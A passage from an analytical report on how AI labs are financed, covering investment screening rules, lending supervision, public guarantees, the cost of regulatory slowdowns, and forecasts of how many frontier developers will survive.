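| Adept | over $410 million | venture investors | kept a smaller agent business in 2024 | cost of models and constant fundraising |
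| Character.AI | $193 million | venture investors | runs chatbots on open models | many users, very little revenue |

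## Investment screening and other ways governments can act on AI finance

Governments can influence who finances an AI lab as well as what the lab may build. Their best-known tool is investment screening, in which officials review cross-border investments and can block them or attach conditions. Screening applies to foreign shareholders, but much of the money behind frontier AI comes from domestic investors, loans, leases and cloud contracts, which governments can influence only by other means.

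### When CFIUS can review a stake

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can review only certain kinds of deal for threats to national security. The president can block or undo a deal on its advice. The US Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) covers two of the kinds of deal CFIUS can review.

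The first is a deal that could give a foreigner control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, even if the investor never uses it. No fixed percentage defines control, but a purely passive holding of 10% or less of the votes does not count.

The second is a smaller stake in a business that works with critical technology, runs critical infrastructure or holds sensitive personal data. CFIUS can review a stake of any size in such a business if it gives the investor at least one of three rights. The first two, listed in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Final CFIUS Regulations Are Effective Today*, are access to important non-public technical information and a seat or observer's place on the board. The third, in the text published by FindLaw, is a role in major decisions beyond voting one's shares. Some investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are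 exempt from this second test.

A frontier lab would probably count as a sensitive business. A company can qualify through critical technology, which mainly means technology whose export the United States controls, or by holding health or financial details on more than a million people. Many chatbot users type in such details.

### Three test deals

Suppose a Gulf state's investment fund offers to finance an American frontier lab.

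The fund first proposes to buy 3% of the lab's shares, with no rights beyond an ordinary shareholder's vote. That gives it neither control nor any of the three rights, so CFIUS cannot review the purchase. If the lab later agreed to give the fund private technical briefings, that new right could bring the holding under review.

The fund then asks for a board observer. An observer can't vote, and the fund still owns only 3%, but CFIUS can now review the deal. The observer would hear when the next model is due, how much computing it needs and whether the lab is short of cash. The lab would have to file in advance if it needed a licence to export its technology to the fund. Otherwise filing is voluntary, but CFIUS can open a review after the deal closes, so cautious investors often file anyway.

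Finally, the fund offers to lend the lab $5 billion secured on its chips. CFIUS generally can't review such a loan unless the loan gives the lender rights typical of a shareholder, such as a share of profits or a board seat. It may review the loan if the borrower is about to default and the lender could take over the business. This deal might escape review even then, because the lender would be seizing equipment rather than a company. Yet the fund may have more influence over the lab than a fund with 3% of the votes, because it can refuse to renew the loan.

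No CFIUS decision about a frontier lab is public, but this is weak evidence that none exists because the law keeps filings confidential. The closest known cases involve AI chip companies. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the US government had made a fund owned by Saudi Aramco sell its shares in Rain AI, a startup that Sam Altman had backed. Cerebras delayed its listing while CFIUS examined a purchase of its shares by G42 of Abu Dhabi. The two companies changed the deal to give G42 only non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the deal.

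### American money in Chinese AI

Since 2 January 2025, the United States has also screened outbound investment, banning some American investments in Chinese technology companies and requiring investors to report others. According to Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*, Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops AI exclusively for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. They also may not invest in one that develops a system trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, or 10^24 if the data is mainly biological. If a company develops a general-purpose system trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, investors only have to report the investment.

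These thresholds missed some of the best Chinese models. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so its final run took about

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek's V3 used a third of the training compute above which the US bans investment. Judged on V3 alone, an American fund could have bought shares in DeepSeek in 2025 and would only have had to notify the Treasury.

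In December 2025 Congress wrote the program into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* explains. The Treasury proposed new rules under the act on 22 October 2026. They would drop the computing thresholds and ban investment in companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* says the change was made because the technology advances too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. The proposed definition of an AI system would include agent software, robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

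The proposal would also make it harder for Chinese companies to escape the rules by moving abroad. The Treasury had struggled to justify reviewing an investment by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, in Manus, a startup that had moved from China to Singapore. Under the proposal, a company would count as Chinese if its main business activities were in China or if a Chinese person could direct its management.

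The existing rules apply until the Treasury finishes the new ones, which the act requires by 13 March 2027. According to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*, a note by the law firm Wiley, the new rules would not be retroactive and would extend the program to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The program has received few notifications so far. The US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) counts about 100 in 21 months, across both chips and AI.

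The proposed rule would still allow some American investment. Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that it would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. An American fund that can't join Moonshot's private rounds might buy its shares once they trade in Hong Kong. The fund would get no board seat, and if it bought from another shareholder, none of its money would reach the lab.

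A complete ban on American investment would take little away from Chinese labs at present, because Beijing already restricts American money and the labs are shorter on chips than on capital.

### Britain and the European Union

| Rules | AI investments covered | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CFIUS | foreign control, or a smaller stake with board, information or decision rights | in force |
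| US outbound program | American stakes in Chinese AI, depending on use and computing | in force, with a broader ban proposed |
| UK National Security and Investment Act | mainly stakes above 25% in AI companies | in force, with a narrower AI definition planned |
| Revised EU regulation | foreign investment in developers of listed AI technologies | in force since July 2026, applies from January 2028 |

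Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, an investor must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. Ministers can also call in a smaller deal for review if it gives the investor material influence, the level of control the British competition authority found Microsoft had over OpenAI. A passive 3% stake would not normally give that much influence, though having a board observer might help to show it.

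UK ministers rarely intervene in the deals they screen. The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, about 16% more than the year before, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025/26 Annual Report Published*. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that the government issued only nine final orders, one of them a prohibition, and that 98.9% of transactions went ahead without intervention.

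In March 2026 the minister responsible, Darren Jones, published the results of a consultation on which companies must notify the government (Jones (2026), in *National Security and Investment Act 2021*). Businesses that only use off-the-shelf AI would no longer have to notify, but those that develop or modify advanced AI still would, according to the UK government's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*. The government planned to bring the legislation to Parliament later that year. According to Goodwin, the changes would also extend compulsory notification to data centers, which would help Britain screen the computing side of AI as well as the labs.

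The act also covers assets and licences. Its first prohibition, in July 2022, stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. A foreign lab that bought a British developer's model without buying the company could face the same kind of review.

The EU's earlier regulation let each member state decide whether to screen foreign investment. The new regulation requires every member state to have a screening system (Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation*). Member states must also require advance approval for investments in companies that research, develop or produce the AI technologies on an EU list, according to Baker McKenzie's *European Union Council Backs Major Reform of Investment Screening* (2026). These duties begin on 17 January 2028 (Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026)). National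 governments will still make the final decision on each investment.

Until then, national rules apply. France generally requires a non-European investor to get approval before reaching 25% of the votes in an unlisted company that works on sensitive technology. The investors in Mistral's Samsung-led round bought about 14% in total, so none could have reached 25% through that round alone. No screening decision on a frontier lab is publicly known in Britain or the EU.

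### What screening can and can't reach

Screening targets foreign owners, who supply only a small part of most labs' money. MGX of Abu Dhabi owns perhaps 1% to 2% of Anthropic. Amazon and Google together own about 28% and supply much of Anthropic's computing, but CFIUS can't review their stakes because both companies are American. It also can't normally review the $34.5 billion of loans financing the chips Anthropic leases, even if some of the lenders are foreign.

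Investment screening also doesn't cover cloud contracts. If an American lab rents a data center in the Gulf, the foreign party is its supplier rather than its shareholder, although the host government can put far more pressure on the lab than an investor with a 3% stake can. The United States can influence that relationship through the export licenses the chips require. Competition law is the main tool for dealing with powerful domestic investors.

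Blocking a foreign funder may hurt small labs more than large ones. Suppose a startup worth $10 billion before the investment is raising $2 billion, including $500 million from a foreign state fund. If the government blocks the fund and other investors fill the gap only at a valuation of $8 billion, the owners give up 20% of the company instead of 16.7%. If nobody fills it, the startup raises a quarter less. Even a deal that CFIUS approves can be delayed by up to 105 days, a long time for a startup that needs the money to pay for computing.

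Alphabet can raise foreign money without CFIUS approval by selling bonds, and it sold $28.7 billion of them in a single quarter. Strict screening would therefore leave the hyperscalers' cost of capital almost unchanged while giving small labs another reason to depend on them. This hasn't mattered much so far because state funds have supplied only a small share of most rounds, though OpenAI's round in autumn 2026 may be an exception.

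### The security case for screening

Supporters of screening argue that investors provide more than money. The Treasury's outbound program is based on the idea that American investment also brings benefits such as managerial advice, contacts and credibility with other investors. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can." The same reasoning applies to foreign investment coming into the country, since a seat on a lab's board could give a foreign government access to confidential information.

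Governments can often protect that information without turning the money away. In the test deals, the fund can keep its 3% and avoid review by giving up the observer, much as G42 gave up votes in Cerebras. A fund that only wants a financial return loses very little by doing this. Screening is hardest on investors who want influence, which it is meant to limit, though delays and uncertainty still affect other investors.

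The case for blocking passive holdings is weaker. A fund with no special rights learns little that other shareholders don't know, and keeping it out would mainly reduce the lab's choice of funders. The government might still block the investment because it believes an authoritarian state shouldn't profit from AI, but that is a moral objection, and CFIUS considers only national security.

### Making labs publish their commitments

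Disclosure rules apply to domestic money too. A company that sells shares to the American public must publish its accounts, major contracts and the risks it faces. Before Anthropic published its filing, outsiders couldn't tell whether its announced computing deals set minimum payments or limits on what it could buy. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains how the filing settled this for several contracts.

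OpenAI has similar commitments and doesn't have to publish them. A government could require any lab above a certain size, listed or not, to report what it owes, when the payments are due and who has guaranteed them. Oracle's lenders would then know more about the customer they ultimately depend on. Borrowing might become harder for a weak lab and easier for one whose finances were stronger than investors feared.

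Even public companies' filings may not show who is doing business with whom. SpaceX reported that a customer it called Customer B accounted for $5.0 billion of its third-quarter revenue, and Anthropic reported buying $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the same quarter. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) note in *Anthropic, Amended* that neither filing connects the two figures, although Bloomberg reported that Customer B was Anthropic. A regulator would need the names of the companies' customers and suppliers to judge how far trouble at one company would spread to the other.

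### Supervising the lenders

Financial regulators can act on AI loans directly. They decide how much of each loan a bank must fund with its shareholders' money, and they can limit how much it lends to one borrower. Insurance regulators have similar powers over insurers' investments. Private credit funds face fewer limits, but banks lend to them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2025, put American and European banks' exposure to funds and other non-bank financial companies at about $4.5 trillion, or 9% of their loans.

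The IMF and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, can warn about risky lending, as the Bank for International Settlements did in its studies of AI borrowing. But only national authorities can make a lender change its behaviour.

Requiring banks to hold more capital would raise the price of AI loans only slightly. If a bank had to fund 20% of each loan with shareholders' money instead of 10%, and shareholders expected 12% while its other funding cost 4%, the loan would cost the bank 0.8 percentage points more. On a $35 billion chip loan repaid over five years, raising the interest rate from 8.5% to 9.3% to cover this would increase the yearly payment from $8.9 billion to $9.1 billion, or about 2%, which a frontier lab could afford.

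A limit on how much banks can lend would do more, because a developer refused a loan must find all the money elsewhere. Much of the effect would reach labs through their suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors quote Anthropic's warning that some of its computing may arrive late, or not at all, if the companies providing it can't get financing. For example, Anthropic's contract with Nscale, which rents out AI computing, requires Nscale only to make its best efforts to raise the money.

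Tighter supervision of lending is hard to time. In a boom, it would meet resistance from those profiting from it. Elon Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. If so, tighter supervision now would worsen a funding shortage that markets have already created. Strict limits on banks alone would also push more lending to private credit funds, where supervisors see less of it.

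### Public guarantees and public shareholdings

Governments can also make capital cheaper. A federal guarantee on the same $35 billion loan might reduce the rate from 8.5% to 5.75%, the rates lenders charged without and with Broadcom's promise in the Anthropic chip deal. The lab would save about $630 million a year, or $3.2 billion over five years. Suppose it has a 20% chance of defaulting, and would do so when it owed $18 billion and the chips would recover 40% of that. The expected cost to taxpayers is

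0.2 × $18 billion × 0.6 ≈ $2.2 billion

The government could charge a fee to cover this. But most of the time it would lose nothing, and in a slump it might have to pay $10.8 billion just as tax revenue was falling. Lenders who can rely on the Treasury also have less reason to check whether the lab can repay them. However, the guarantee could help a lab that no chip supplier or hyperscaler would back, and so keep more developers competing.

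A federal backstop for AI has been unpopular in Washington. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested one in November 2025 and quickly backed away after criticism. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. But public credit already supports the industry indirectly. That month, the US Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity.

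Buying shares in AI developers would give taxpayers part of the gains. The US government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) raised the prospect of similar stakes in AI developers. A large public stake would probably reassure lenders, who might expect the government to rescue the developer. Voting shares could also give the government influence, as China's national AI fund obtained in DeepSeek. But the government would lose money whenever its own regulators delayed one of the developer's models.

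### Do fixed payments make it costly to slow down?

Regulators may soon want to delay some uses of new AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that American law limit how fast labs can use AI to build better AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. The passage, as quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, does not mention sales, so the lab could presumably start selling the model during the wait.

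The main immediate drawback would be slower research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that researchers could carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their title gives their estimate of the delay to superintelligence. Using related modelling, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A lab's next models, and the revenue from them, might therefore arrive weeks or months late.

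A delay in releasing the model would cost money sooner. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block commercial releases that pose an unacceptable risk. The table shows estimates of how such a delay might affect Anthropic's revenue, which grew by $5.4 billion from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. The estimates assume that revenue would otherwise keep growing by that amount each quarter and that all of the growth depends on new models.

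| | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Firm payments to suppliers, due in any case | $10.8 billion | $16.2 billion |
| Revenue lost if sales catch up immediately | $3.6 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Revenue lost if sales stay behind for a year | $14.4 billion | $21.6 billion |

The first row comes from the payments that Cape Fear Advisors report for the 12 months from October 2026, excluding those that depend on conditions or that Anthropic can cancel. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it waits, so the only cost of waiting is the lost revenue.

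Fixed payments make that loss harder to offset. A lab that rents computing by the day can rent less when it has fewer customers. In the third quarter, Anthropic's computing costs were 58 cents per dollar of revenue. If serving customers took about 40% of that, as in 2025, a lab with flexible contracts would save about $1.3 billion on $5.4 billion of lost sales. A lab with take-or-pay contracts would save nothing, so the same delay would cost it roughly 30% more. Anthropic could end its two SpaceX agreements, which cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but only with 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in early 2027. A 90-day delay would therefore end before canceling them saved any money.

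Anthropic could afford one such delay. Even the largest loss in the table is less than a tenth of its cash after the listing, and it could use the spare chips for research or to replace expensive short-term rentals. It has already accepted some delay voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh. The rise suggests that shareholders did not expect fixed payments to make the delay ruinous, though the shares had swung widely since the listing and other news may have moved them.

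Anthropic is less willing to go much further alone. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as committing it to slow down only if the whole industry does. The prospectus also describes using AI to improve AI as central to the business, and warns that rivals will win if Anthropic doesn't achieve it. A lab that waited alone could lose customers to a competitor's newer model, because most of them can leave at short notice. If every lab waited, customers would have no newer model to switch to, and more of the revenue would be delayed rather than lost.

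A general rule would still be hardest on the labs with the weakest finances. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter and needs better models to restart its growth. An extra 90 days of losses at that rate would use up about a tenth of the $130 billion it reports having, and might frighten investors during a funding round. Its suppliers and their lenders would then have reason to lobby for an exemption.

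Fixed payments matter most in a long slowdown. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take a slowdown of many years. Anthropic's firm and conditional payments together rise to an average of $117 billion a year between late 2027 and 2030. Some of the conditional contracts might lapse, since nearly all the money under them is due after September 2027. A government that ordered a long slowdown could let labs postpone the remaining payments, but suppliers such as Oracle would then bear the loss.

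## Forecasting how many developers will remain at the frontier

Forecasts of how many AI developers will stay at the frontier vary widely, partly because forecasters count different things. Some count models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Others count developers whose models are close to the best, or companies that own AI chips. The number of large models is growing quickly, the number of leading developers has barely changed since late 2024, and ownership of the chips is becoming more concentrated.

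### Models, developers and owners

Regulators often single out AI models by how much computing went into training them. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. A list by Epoch AI that runs to about mid-2025 contains 33 models above that line, from only 12 developers. OpenAI and Google made 14 of the models. The list includes a model from the oil company Saudi Aramco and two from Inflection, which has since stopped competing at the frontier. It leaves out DeepSeek's V3, which fell below the line but outperformed several models on the list.

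Ranking models by quality gives a shorter list. On the Arena website, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the votes produce ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481, according to the university institute Stanford HAI (2026). Alibaba followed with 1,449 and DeepSeek with 1,424. If two models are D points apart, the better one should win a share of votes equal to

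1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Anthropic's model would therefore beat OpenAI's in 53% of comparisons and DeepSeek's in 61%.

The number of developers "near" the best also depends on how far behind a developer can be and still count as near. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Epoch AI also finds that the best downloadable models have been about four months behind since January 2026. A three-month limit would usually include only American companies, while an eight-month limit would also include the strongest Chinese ones.

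Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Of these five, only Google was among the four leading developers on Arena. Epoch AI also notes that xAI, before SpaceX bought it, was the only major independent developer that owned most of the computing it used.

Several developers can remain even when a few companies own most of the chips, because an owner such as Amazon can rent chips to more than one of them. Much of the supply also goes to users outside the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-supplied labs together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

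### Forecasts of model counts

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 training operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They projected the total compute developers would use for training and divided it among models of different sizes, based on how developers had divided it in the past.

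They also counted models that take at least a tenth as much computing as the largest training run so far. That forecast is nearly flat, at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Cheaper computing lets more developers reach a fixed threshold each year, but this threshold rises with the largest run, so it gets no easier to reach.

A rival forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), predicts about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It forecasts 11 models near the largest training run in 2030, with 3 and 56 in its alternative scenarios. The scenarios differ mainly in their assumptions about money. In the lowest, AI progress disappoints investors, the largest computing cluster costs $30 billion in 2030, and only one or two developers keep spending at that level. In the highest, the largest cluster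 costs $1 trillion and many developers can raise enough money to keep up.

Dividing these counts by the average number of models per developer gives a rough number of developers. The 33 models on the mid-2025 list averaged 2.75 per developer. At that rate, 11 to 16 models near the largest run would come from about four to six developers. The true number could be higher, because the list covers more than two years and few developers make that many large models in a single year.

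It is too early to judge these forecasts, but the low end of Kumar and Manning's range looks easy to reach. Going from 33 models in mid-2025 to 103 by the end of 2028 would require growth of 38% a year, and reaching 306 would require 89%. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months.

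The forecast for the higher threshold is harder to check because leading developers now publish too little about their training runs for outsiders to count the models reliably. Epoch AI projected ten models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2026, and the mid-2025 list had two, one of them a speculative estimate. The forecast may prove too high, because it assumed that investment in the largest run would triple each year, while the cost of the most expensive known run has only doubled.

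### Forecasts of developers

Forecasters have rarely predicted the number of developers directly. One exception is *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023), a question on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions. In November 2025, the pooled answer was six. That matches Stanford HAI's list if Alibaba and DeepSeek count, but is two too many if only the four closest labs do. The question had less than two months left by then, so the answer was closer to a count of existing labs than a forecast.

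Amazon's Andy Jassy expects six to eight comparable models, but reaching that number would require new developers to enter or Chinese developers to catch up. On another Metaculus question, forecasters gave a 41% chance that, before 2030, at most one new lab would become a leader within two years of its founding, and a 45% chance that two or three would.

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when six young labs will have a frontier model. A lab qualifies if it ranks in the top five on a recognized index or, if it releases nothing, convinces independent experts that it has one. The forecast ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

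| Lab | Money raised | Computing at end of 2028 | First frontier model | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | about $8 billion | 0.29 GW | April 2031 | 2027 to 2039 |
| Reflection AI | about $4.6 billion | 0.12 GW | October 2031 | 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | over $2 billion | 0.9 GW | January 2032 | 2028 to 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 0.16 GW | October 2036 | 2029 to never |
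| Discovery Loop | first round not closed | 0.21 GW | January 2038 | 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | about $1 billion | 0.028 GW | June 2039 | 2030 to never |

OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so even the best-supplied of these labs would have less than half as much three years later. Early results support the pessimism. Reflection's first model, released in October 2026, scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's index, when fifth place required a score of 54. But a top-five test can't show whether the number of frontier labs is growing, because each lab that enters the top five displaces another. The forecasts are also weakest for labs such as AMI, which has chosen not to build the kind of model these rankings measure.

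Investors' willingness to fund so many labs doesn't prove that the market can support them. In *The Intelligence Consolidation*, tmychow points out that Sequoia Capital has backed OpenAI, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection. An investor might back several labs because it expects more than one to succeed, or because nobody knows which one will.

### A simple model of entry

A textbook model shows how the cost of capital could limit the number of developers. Suppose n identical developers sell the same service. The most any buyer would pay for a unit is a, and the price falls by one dollar for every extra unit sold. Serving a unit costs c, and each developer has a fixed cost of F a year.

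Each developer chooses how much to sell, given what its rivals sell. Its best choice is half of what is left of a − c after subtracting the rivals' sales. If all of them sell the same quantity q, then

q = (a − c − (n − 1)q) / 2, so q = (a − c) / (n + 1)

The margin on each unit also works out at (a − c)/(n + 1), so each developer's yearly profit before fixed costs is the square of that amount. New developers enter until this profit only just covers F, which gives

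n = (a − c)/√F − 1

The yearly fixed cost F comes from spending K on computing. Investors want a yearly return r on that spending, and the equipment loses a share d of its value each year, so F = (r + d)K.

Take $35 billion of chips that lose 20% of their value a year, in a market where five developers break even at a 6% cost of capital. Each then has a fixed cost of $9.1 billion. At 20%, the fixed cost is $14 billion, and n + 1 falls from 6 to

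6 × √(0.26/0.40) ≈ 4.84

That leaves room for 3.84 developers, or about four. If four stayed, each would earn $13.1 billion before fixed costs, $0.9 billion too little to cover them.

A more than threefold rise in the cost of capital therefore removes one of the five developers. If the outlay K quadruples instead, while the market stays the same, n + 1 halves to three and only two developers break even. Anthropic's computing bill has been roughly quadrupling every year.

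The number holds steady if profits grow as fast as the outlay. For a given n, the industry's total profit before fixed costs is proportional to (a − c)². If that profit pool and K both grow by a factor g, then

(√g × (a − c)) / √(g × F) = (a − c)/√F

and n doesn't change. A threefold yearly increase in spending is sustainable for five developers if the profit pool also triples. Revenue is only a rough guide to that pool, since developers can increase sales by cutting prices.

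### What the model leaves out

Developers don't all pay the same for capital. If four of the five can raise money at 6% and the fifth pays 20%, the four still break even, but the fifth loses $4.9 billion a year on the same chips. Using an average cost of capital would hide this loss, and the developer that pays the most for capital is usually the one that has to leave.

If all owners wanted only their money back, r would be zero and the same market could hold 5.8 developers. Some owners also accept losses, so Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and a government that wants a national champion can each keep one more lab going than the formula allows, as long as they can fund it.

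The model assumes that developers choose quantities and let the price adjust. If they sold identical AI models and competed on price, two developers would be enough to push the price down to the serving cost, much as Korinek and Vipra described the market in 2024. Real AI models differ enough to weaken price competition, and customers often pay much more for one that completes a difficult task.

The model's biggest omission is that developers choose how much to spend. It treats K as a set cost of entry, but a lab can outspend its rivals to build a better AI model, and the others then have to match its spending or lose customers.

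### Why a bigger market may not hold more firms

John Sutton studied this kind of competition in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). If the fixed cost of entry stays the same, a larger market has room for more firms. In the entry model, quadrupling the profit pool would raise the number of firms from five to eleven. But when buyers prefer products that cost more to develop or advertise, a larger market also increases the reward for outspending rivals. Fixed costs then rise with the market, and the number of firms may not rise at all.

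In one version of Sutton's model, buyers spend a fixed total S, and each of n equal firms earns S/n² before fixed costs. A firm that makes its product 1% better than its rivals' increases that profit by about 2(n − 1)²/n percent. Suppose the improvement raises its fixed cost by β percent. Firms stop escalating when the gain equals the cost, and firms stop entering when profit equals fixed cost, so

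β = 2(n − 1)² / n

The equation no longer contains the market's size S, so the number of firms that can survive depends only on β, which measures how steeply costs rise with quality. Five firms can survive if β is 6.4, but only three if it is about 2.7. Few firms survive when β is low because improvement is cheap, which gives each firm a strong reason to outspend the others. With a higher β, returns to spending diminish faster, so firms stop escalating their spending sooner and more of them can survive.

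Sutton tested the idea on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Where firms advertised little, as in salt and sugar, larger markets could be much less concentrated. In heavily advertised products such as breakfast cereals, a few firms kept large shares even in the biggest markets.

AI since 2024 fits this pattern fairly well. The four labs that led Arena in November 2024 also led it in March 2026, although Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown about thirtyfold since the start of 2025. Over those 16 months, the gap between first and fourth place shrank from 54 points to 22. But two snapshots of one ranking can't rule out other explanations, such as chip shortages or the time it takes to build a lab. Nobody has measured β for AI either, so Sutton's argument gives a reason to doubt that growth will add developers, but it can't be used to estimate how many will remain.

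### Can a lab survive a year without new money?

The entry model describes where an industry might settle. For the next year or two, cash is a better guide. A simple test is

cash after a year = cash now + operating cash flow − increase in payments due + new money

Operating cash flow already has a lab's current computing costs subtracted, so the test subtracts only the increase in those costs. The table shows the results for Anthropic and OpenAI over a year in which neither can sell shares or take out new loans, and revenue and other costs stay at their latest quarterly rates.

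| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | $251 billion | $141 billion |
| Operating cash flow | +$6 billion | −$54 billion |
| Increase in payments due | −$31 billion | −$50 billion |
| New shares and loans | none | none |
| Cash after a year | $226 billion | $37 billion |
| Cash if revenue also halves | $192 billion | $12 billion |

Anthropic's starting figure is its June cash plus the proceeds of its listing. Its operating cash flow is its third-quarter operating result, excluding the non-cash donation charge. The increase in payments is the $70.7 billion it owes suppliers over 12 months minus its current computing bill of about $40 billion a year.

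OpenAI's figures are much less certain. The test counts everything OpenAI reported having in September as cash and adds the $11 billion it raised in November. It also counts the whole operating loss as cash spent, which probably makes OpenAI look weaker than it is. OpenAI doesn't publish its payments by year, so the table assumes its computing bill doubles from the $50 billion its president, Greg Brockman, gave for 2026. If the bill instead tripled, as it did in 2026, the money would run out after about 11 months.

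Both labs pass on the main assumptions, but OpenAI would start the second year with enough money for only about four more months at the same rate of spending, and would have to cut back well before then. Anthropic could let its computing bill quadruple, as it has in recent years, and still have about $137 billion left after a year, but it could not afford to let the bill quadruple a second time.

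Existing commitments could help both labs, since Anthropic can pay Broadcom some rent in notes and OpenAI may still receive Amazon's conditional $35 billion. But the test assumes that suppliers can deliver. If lenders stopped lending to Oracle and its landlords, OpenAI could have cash but too few chips.

A young lab has far less money to spare. Reflection rents chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month, according to FutureSearch. That is $1.8 billion a year, or two fifths of all the money Reflection has raised. It can end the lease with 90 days' notice, which would save the company but leave it without most of its computing power.

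### Matsuoka's scenarios to 2030

In July 2026 Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at Japan's RIKEN institute, published a longer-range study of training costs and computing owners. It projects that a frontier training run will cost between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030, up from $1.5 billion in 2026. The calculation assumes that developers use 2.5 times as much computing each year. Computing gets 25% cheaper each year in the lower case and 10% cheaper if the memory shortage continues, so

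$1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)^4 ≈ $18.5 billion

$1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.90)^4 ≈ $38.4 billion

The cost of matching the previous frontier by adapting an open model falls from $40 million to about $5 million. Matsuoka concludes that frontier models will become a luxury product and that most everyday work will go to cheaper models.

Matsuoka also argues that companies with older chips have a lasting advantage. Generating text depends mainly on how fast chips can move data from memory, so the study compares the cost of moving a petabyte. In 2026 it is about $0.174 for a company buying new chips and $0.054 for one running chips it has already paid for. The gap narrows in 2027 and widens again as companies pay off each generation of chips.

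| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating landlords | 25% | owners of older chips set low prices, and labs rent from them |
| Crash | 25% | demand disappoints, new data centers lose value, and a major lab needs rescue or a merger |
| Demand catches up | 20% | AI use grows at least 2.5-fold a year and fills all the data centers |
| Premium systems | 18% | ordinary models become cheap, but customers still pay for the hardest tasks |
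| Geopolitical split | 12% | export controls on models divide the market |

None of the scenarios includes an estimate of how many developers would remain. The crash would probably reduce that number most directly. Several labs could survive in the landlord scenario because they could rent chips without paying for their own data centers.

Several of the projection's assumptions are doubtful. Starting from $500 million, which is closer to Epoch AI's estimates, would reduce the 2030 range to between $6 billion and $13 billion. Even $18 billion is less than half of what Anthropic already spends on computing in a year, so the final training run alone would not exclude a lab with Anthropic's revenue. The projection also leaves out the computing needed to run experiments and serve customers.

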